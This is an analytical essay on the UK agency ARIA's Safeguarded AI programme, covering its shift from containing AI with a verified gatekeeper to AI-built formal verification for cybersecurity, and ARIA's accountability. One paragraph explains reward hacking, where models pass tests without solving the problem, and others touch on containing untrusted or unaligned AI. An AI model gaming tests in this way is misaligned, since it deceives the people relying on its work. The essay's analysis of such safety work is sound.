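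That argument supports public money in general, not ARIA in particular. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the British government promised the AI Security Institute an extra £120m in October 2026. That is twice Safeguarded AI's entire budget. ARIA's own test is whether anyone else would do the work, and its cheapest awards, the £5m or so for theory, meet it most convincingly. The £22m for cybersecurity is harder to justify, because private funders had already backed Theorem's work in the same field. But some of those projects protect widely used code that no single company has enough reason to secure, such as software on millions of Android devices, and public money may still add a good deal there.

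## Changing course and answering for the money

ARIA changed the direction of Safeguarded AI in late 2025, starting with the machine-learning strand. It then allocated £22m to cybersecurity, which it had not planned to do when it launched the programme.

### How the plan changed

ARIA was about to close applications for the strand's £18m, which would have paid one institution to train AI systems for the programme. Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would more likely than not select nobody. He now expected AI companies to develop most of the necessary capabilities anyway, so a dedicated team would add little. Dalrymple recalls in his interview with ARIA that it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. They then called Ilan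 Gur, the chief executive at the time, who agreed too.

The £18m went to the tooling strand. Its tools, originally for proving things about controllers of physical systems, would now also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents working together. Dalrymple's favourite idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids and water systems. Kathleen Fisher, who was about to succeed Gur, had led a DARPA programme, HACMS, whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter.

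ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications strand, which would have covered physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. First-phase projects kept their funding until their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director.

In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than the programme's founders expected and because a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also concedes on its programme page that the applications strand was based on the mistaken assumption that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available.

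### A quick exit or a bad choice

ARIA handled the machine-learning strand well. It kept the £18m, and stopping cost it little beyond the planning grants, for which it had offered £1m. A funder that had to finish every competition would have spent weeks reading applications it expected to reject, or felt some pressure to pick a winner.

Part of the burden of this flexibility fell on the applicants. Serious applicants had to find staff, write a research plan and ask donors for the pledges that ARIA required, though the planning grants funded some of that work. Teams in the applications strand also lost the chance to apply for a second phase, which no longer exists. One of these teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. It can still finish its current project. If ARIA changes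 course often, good teams may hesitate to apply for its funding.

ARIA could arguably have foreseen the change, since it hires directors for their knowledge of a field and the pace of AI progress was central to this one. Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. But many other specialists also underestimated the pace, and he had divided the plan so that one strand could be dropped without ending the others.

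The political assumptions are harder to excuse than the machine-learning decision, which looks like a quick exit from a reasonable bet. The hope of a consensus looks like a poor bet from the start. Meta put its Llama 2 model online for anyone to download in July 2023, seven months before Dalrymple published the thesis, so there was already reason to doubt that companies would keep powerful models to themselves. Agreement on gatekeepers also depended on governments and rival companies over which ARIA had no influence.

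ARIA's own standard is too lenient to show whether a director chose projects well. Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025 that the only failure is to notice that something isn't working and do nothing about it. Suraj Bramhavar, the first director to launch a programme, met that standard by moving to close two projects within six months, but a director who chose badly and then cancelled everything would also meet it.

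### What remains of the alignment aim

The 2024 plan was to contain AI systems so that nobody had to trust them, while the new plan is mainly to use AI to make other things more secure. Ammann wants fleets of AI agents to produce software, chip designs and control systems, along with proofs that these are correct, so that society can better withstand attacks and accidents.

This still has some bearing on unaligned AI, because a verified firewall at a water company would resist an attack whether a criminal had ordered it or an AI system had started it unprompted. But the firewall would not change the AI system's goals, and it would not help if the system did its damage by persuading people or by acting inside the company that built it.

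Part of the gatekeeper may still be built. Ammann's list of later applications includes a controller with a monitor and a backup, certified as a single system. The programme still pays for work on who should decide which risks are acceptable.

The bigger change is in the programme's assumptions. Dalrymple designed the gatekeeper so that the motives of the AI system behind it would not matter. Ammann also wants to avoid blind trust, but concedes that how much AI agents can help the programme depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The thesis leaves open whether to assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme therefore now depends, to some extent, on other people keeping those models aligned.

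Companies often train models to program by rewarding code that passes a set of tests, but a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A proof is harder to cheat because it has to hold in every case. AI companies could use ARIA's open-source tools to train models with proofs instead, which Dalrymple sees as a further benefit and calls a win-win. This might well make models more reliable, but it would also make them more capable, partly at public expense, which conflicts with the idea of ARIA as a counterweight to the companies.

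### Testing the tooling bet

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

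These results support the decision to cancel the machine-learning strand, since a new team with £18m would have struggled to keep up. They also support an idea central to the programme, that people can let an untrusted AI system search for a proof as long as a trusted program checks the proof.

The case for some of the new tooling is less clear. Ammann argues that today's proof software was built for people, and that AI agents working in parallel on far larger proofs will need something different. The thesis describes a database that checks each theorem as it stores it and lets many agents explore separate paths without waiting for each other. But AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both learned on Lean, which was built for people, so existing software may take AI agents further than Ammann expects. ARIA could test this by giving the same large verification job to agents using Lean and agents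 using the new database.

An Olympiad problem fits in a few lines and mathematicians agree on what it means, so anyone who trusts the checker can ignore the details of the proof. Even so, people had to translate the problems into Lean before AlphaProof could start. A specification for a firewall or a hospital's power supply is much longer and easier to get wrong. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort on checking specifications as proofs become easier to produce. The tooling strand pays for software that looks for hidden assumptions and missing cases, and for a common language in which engineers can combine models of physical processes, chance events and computer programs. ARIA's money is better spent on these than on a faster database, because companies that prove theorems have less reason to build them.

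### Who can question ARIA

The details of how ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand are public because ARIA chose to publish an interview about it. The public has no general right to see emails about the decision, because Parliament left ARIA out of the Freedom of Information Act, which requires most UK public bodies to answer requests for information.

The science minister defended this in the House of Lords in July 2025, arguing that ARIA is small and should spend its time on research rather than administration. It had already spent 300 hours in a few months on requests for environmental information, which it does have to answer. The minister also cited the founders of the original US agency, who thought other countries had failed to copy it because they controlled everything too tightly.

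A peer replied that DARPA is subject to US freedom of information law. The minister answered that DARPA is much larger. Labour voted to end ARIA's exemption when it was in opposition in 2021, but in government it has no plans to do so. The news site openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) reported that a ruling by the information regulator had forced the previous government to release its internal discussions of the exemption, and that experts thought these discussions confirmed how weak the government's case was.

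The administrative argument has some merit, but 300 hours is only about eight weeks' work for one person, at an agency that spends more than £150m a year. Full freedom of information would bring many more requests, but ARIA could hire a few people to deal with them.

ARIA publishes the recipients of its programme funding, its operating payments and the regional spread of its money, and the National Audit Office audits it every year. Outsiders can therefore find out where the money went much more easily than they can find out why ARIA spent it that way.

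A legal right to environmental information can help people obtain records that a funder has refused to release. In August 2024 the journalists Peter Geoghegan and Lucas Amin asked about Scoping Our Planet, an ARIA project that funds climate measurement. ARIA denied that this was environmental information and maintained that position after an internal review. Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) reports that ARIA reversed its position in February 2025, after the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) intervened, and released detailed records. In a later case about climate cooling, the ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026) found that ARIA had handed over the project proposals and probably held nothing more. The right to environmental information would cover few decisions about AI research.

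Parliamentary committees can question ARIA's leaders in public, but they cannot reverse a grant. Even the expert committee for ARIA's climate-cooling programme can only advise and make its concerns public, so ARIA could still fund an experiment the committee had warned against.

Publicity can be enough to bring about a change when the issue is simple. On 2 September 2026 it became public that Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, was joining Anthropic to run its international affairs and meant to keep both roles. Officials had known since 31 July. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, told MPs that officials had agreed to it on condition that Clifford stayed out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance*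 (2026). Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. Clifford presented this as a personal choice, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced it. In *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, Stan (2026) thinks the facts fit both accounts.

ARIA's board does not choose programmes, so Clifford could probably have done little to steer Safeguarded AI. The episode still somewhat weakens the argument that public funders are independent of AI companies, because the department had been willing to let an Anthropic executive chair ARIA. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November to allow a handover, and ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic before then.

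Fisher faced a different complaint in the Lords on 8 September. ARIA pays "activation partners" to help turn research into companies, and the former science minister Paul Drayson asked why most of these partners were American. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Drayson feared they would help US investors acquire the best of ARIA's work. Fisher replied that the partners must set up in the UK and invest all the money there, and that it matters more for a young company to survive than for its investors to be British. Drayson's question about taxpayers' money is reasonable, but it has little bearing on Safeguarded AI's tools, which ARIA plans to give away to everyone.

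### How philanthropists answer for their money

No parliamentary committee oversees Coefficient Giving, and it has no duty to answer requests for documents, so outsiders rely mostly on what it chooses to release. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the funder says it lists the "vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months. It withholds a few because publicity could endanger the recipients or make their work much less effective.

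Open Philanthropy now explains less about its grants than it used to. It wrote a short page about most of them from 2012 until mid-2025. In *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, it hoped that philanthropists would increasingly share their reasoning and mistakes, but warned that this takes time. Elsewhere it described drafts that took weeks or months to publish because staff consulted the people affected, though it thought the benefits were worth the time.

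The grants database was also incomplete. Open Philanthropy admits in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* that the database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), their contribution more than doubled in 2025 while total giving rose by over half, so their share is now probably about a fifth. The funder has since moved to a separate database for each of its funds.

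ARIA explains its reasons for backing an agenda more fully than Coefficient Giving does, because it publishes a thesis for every programme. Coefficient Giving has been more open about its errors, including its slowness on technical safety research.

Openness does not help a grantee whose donor loses interest. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several smaller areas of work, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said it had spread itself too thin and its leaders wanted to focus on work they felt more committed to. It apologised to the grantees and stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. The decision came from Good Ventures, not from the Open Philanthropy staff who had investigated and recommended the grants.

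One grantee, the research group Rethink Priorities, had relied on this money for much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another funder promised to support its insect research through 2026, but related projects had no secure funding. Good Ventures later became willing to consider some areas it had avoided, including research on whether AI systems could have morally important interests, but this came too late for any team that had already broken up.

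ARIA cancelled almost a third of its £59m programme, a larger share than Good Ventures cut. But ARIA honoured existing contracts and spent the money on the same broad agenda, whereas Good Ventures stopped funding whole lines of work.

### When the government changes its mind

A good record does not protect a public agency from politicians. In August 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, strongly endorsed ARPA-E after a multi-year review. They found that since 2009 it had given more than $4.2bn to over 1,700 projects, which had led to at least 173 companies that raised a further $15.2bn from private investors. Some of those companies might have found investors without ARPA-E, but few research funders could show comparable results. President Trump has still repeatedly tried to abolish the agency or deprive it of money (Hiar, 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten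 US energy innovation, National Academies warns*).

Safeguarded AI would have fewer measurable results to show a hostile minister. Nobody can count the catastrophes a safety programme prevented, and most of Safeguarded AI's tools will be free, so they may never produce impressive investment figures.

British politics has already disrupted ARIA's supervision. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) concerns the government's decision, announced in July 2026 after Andy Burnham became prime minister, to abolish the department that sponsored ARIA. The agency now answers to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The law protects ARIA from dissolution until 2032 but does not fix its budget, so a government that disliked it could cut its funding to very little. Such a cut could at least be challenged in Parliament, whereas Good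 Ventures had already told the affected grantees by the time it announced its decision.

### Judging the programme in 2027

Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. Ammann hopes it will have an effect through the verified systems it funds, tools that others keep using, and changes in what experts and regulators believe is possible. The thesis sets no numerical targets for any of these, so ARIA could describe almost any result as a success. ARIA could avoid that by announcing some tests in advance.

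The verified systems are the easiest to test. ARIA's cybersecurity call already pays some teams to attack what the others build. The attacking teams could spend the same time and money on the ordinary software that each verified component is meant to replace, and ARIA could publish the number of serious flaws found in each. ARIA should also record how many hours of human work each proof took, since the programme is based on the hope that AI can make verification require little human work.

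While still ARIA's chair, Clifford told MPs that a programme has failed if it has run for three to five years and nobody else wants to take it on. That is a demanding test for the tools. In 2028 it will be possible to count the people who use and maintain them without being paid by ARIA, and to ask those people why they didn't use Lean instead.

A change in beliefs is the hardest effect to attribute to ARIA, because the AI companies' own progress is also changing what people expect of formal verification. Decisions would be better evidence of ARIA's influence. For example, a regulator might accept a proof certificate as part of the safety case for a medical device, or an AI company might agree to run a system only within proven limits.

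A programme could do well on all of these and still contribute little to alignment. The most useful result for alignment would be a proof about how an AI system behaves when it controls something, even a small simulated grid, with a specification that independent engineers consider complete. The machine-learning strand was supposed to produce such a proof. The most likely source is now one of the first-phase application projects, which ARIA has allowed to finish.
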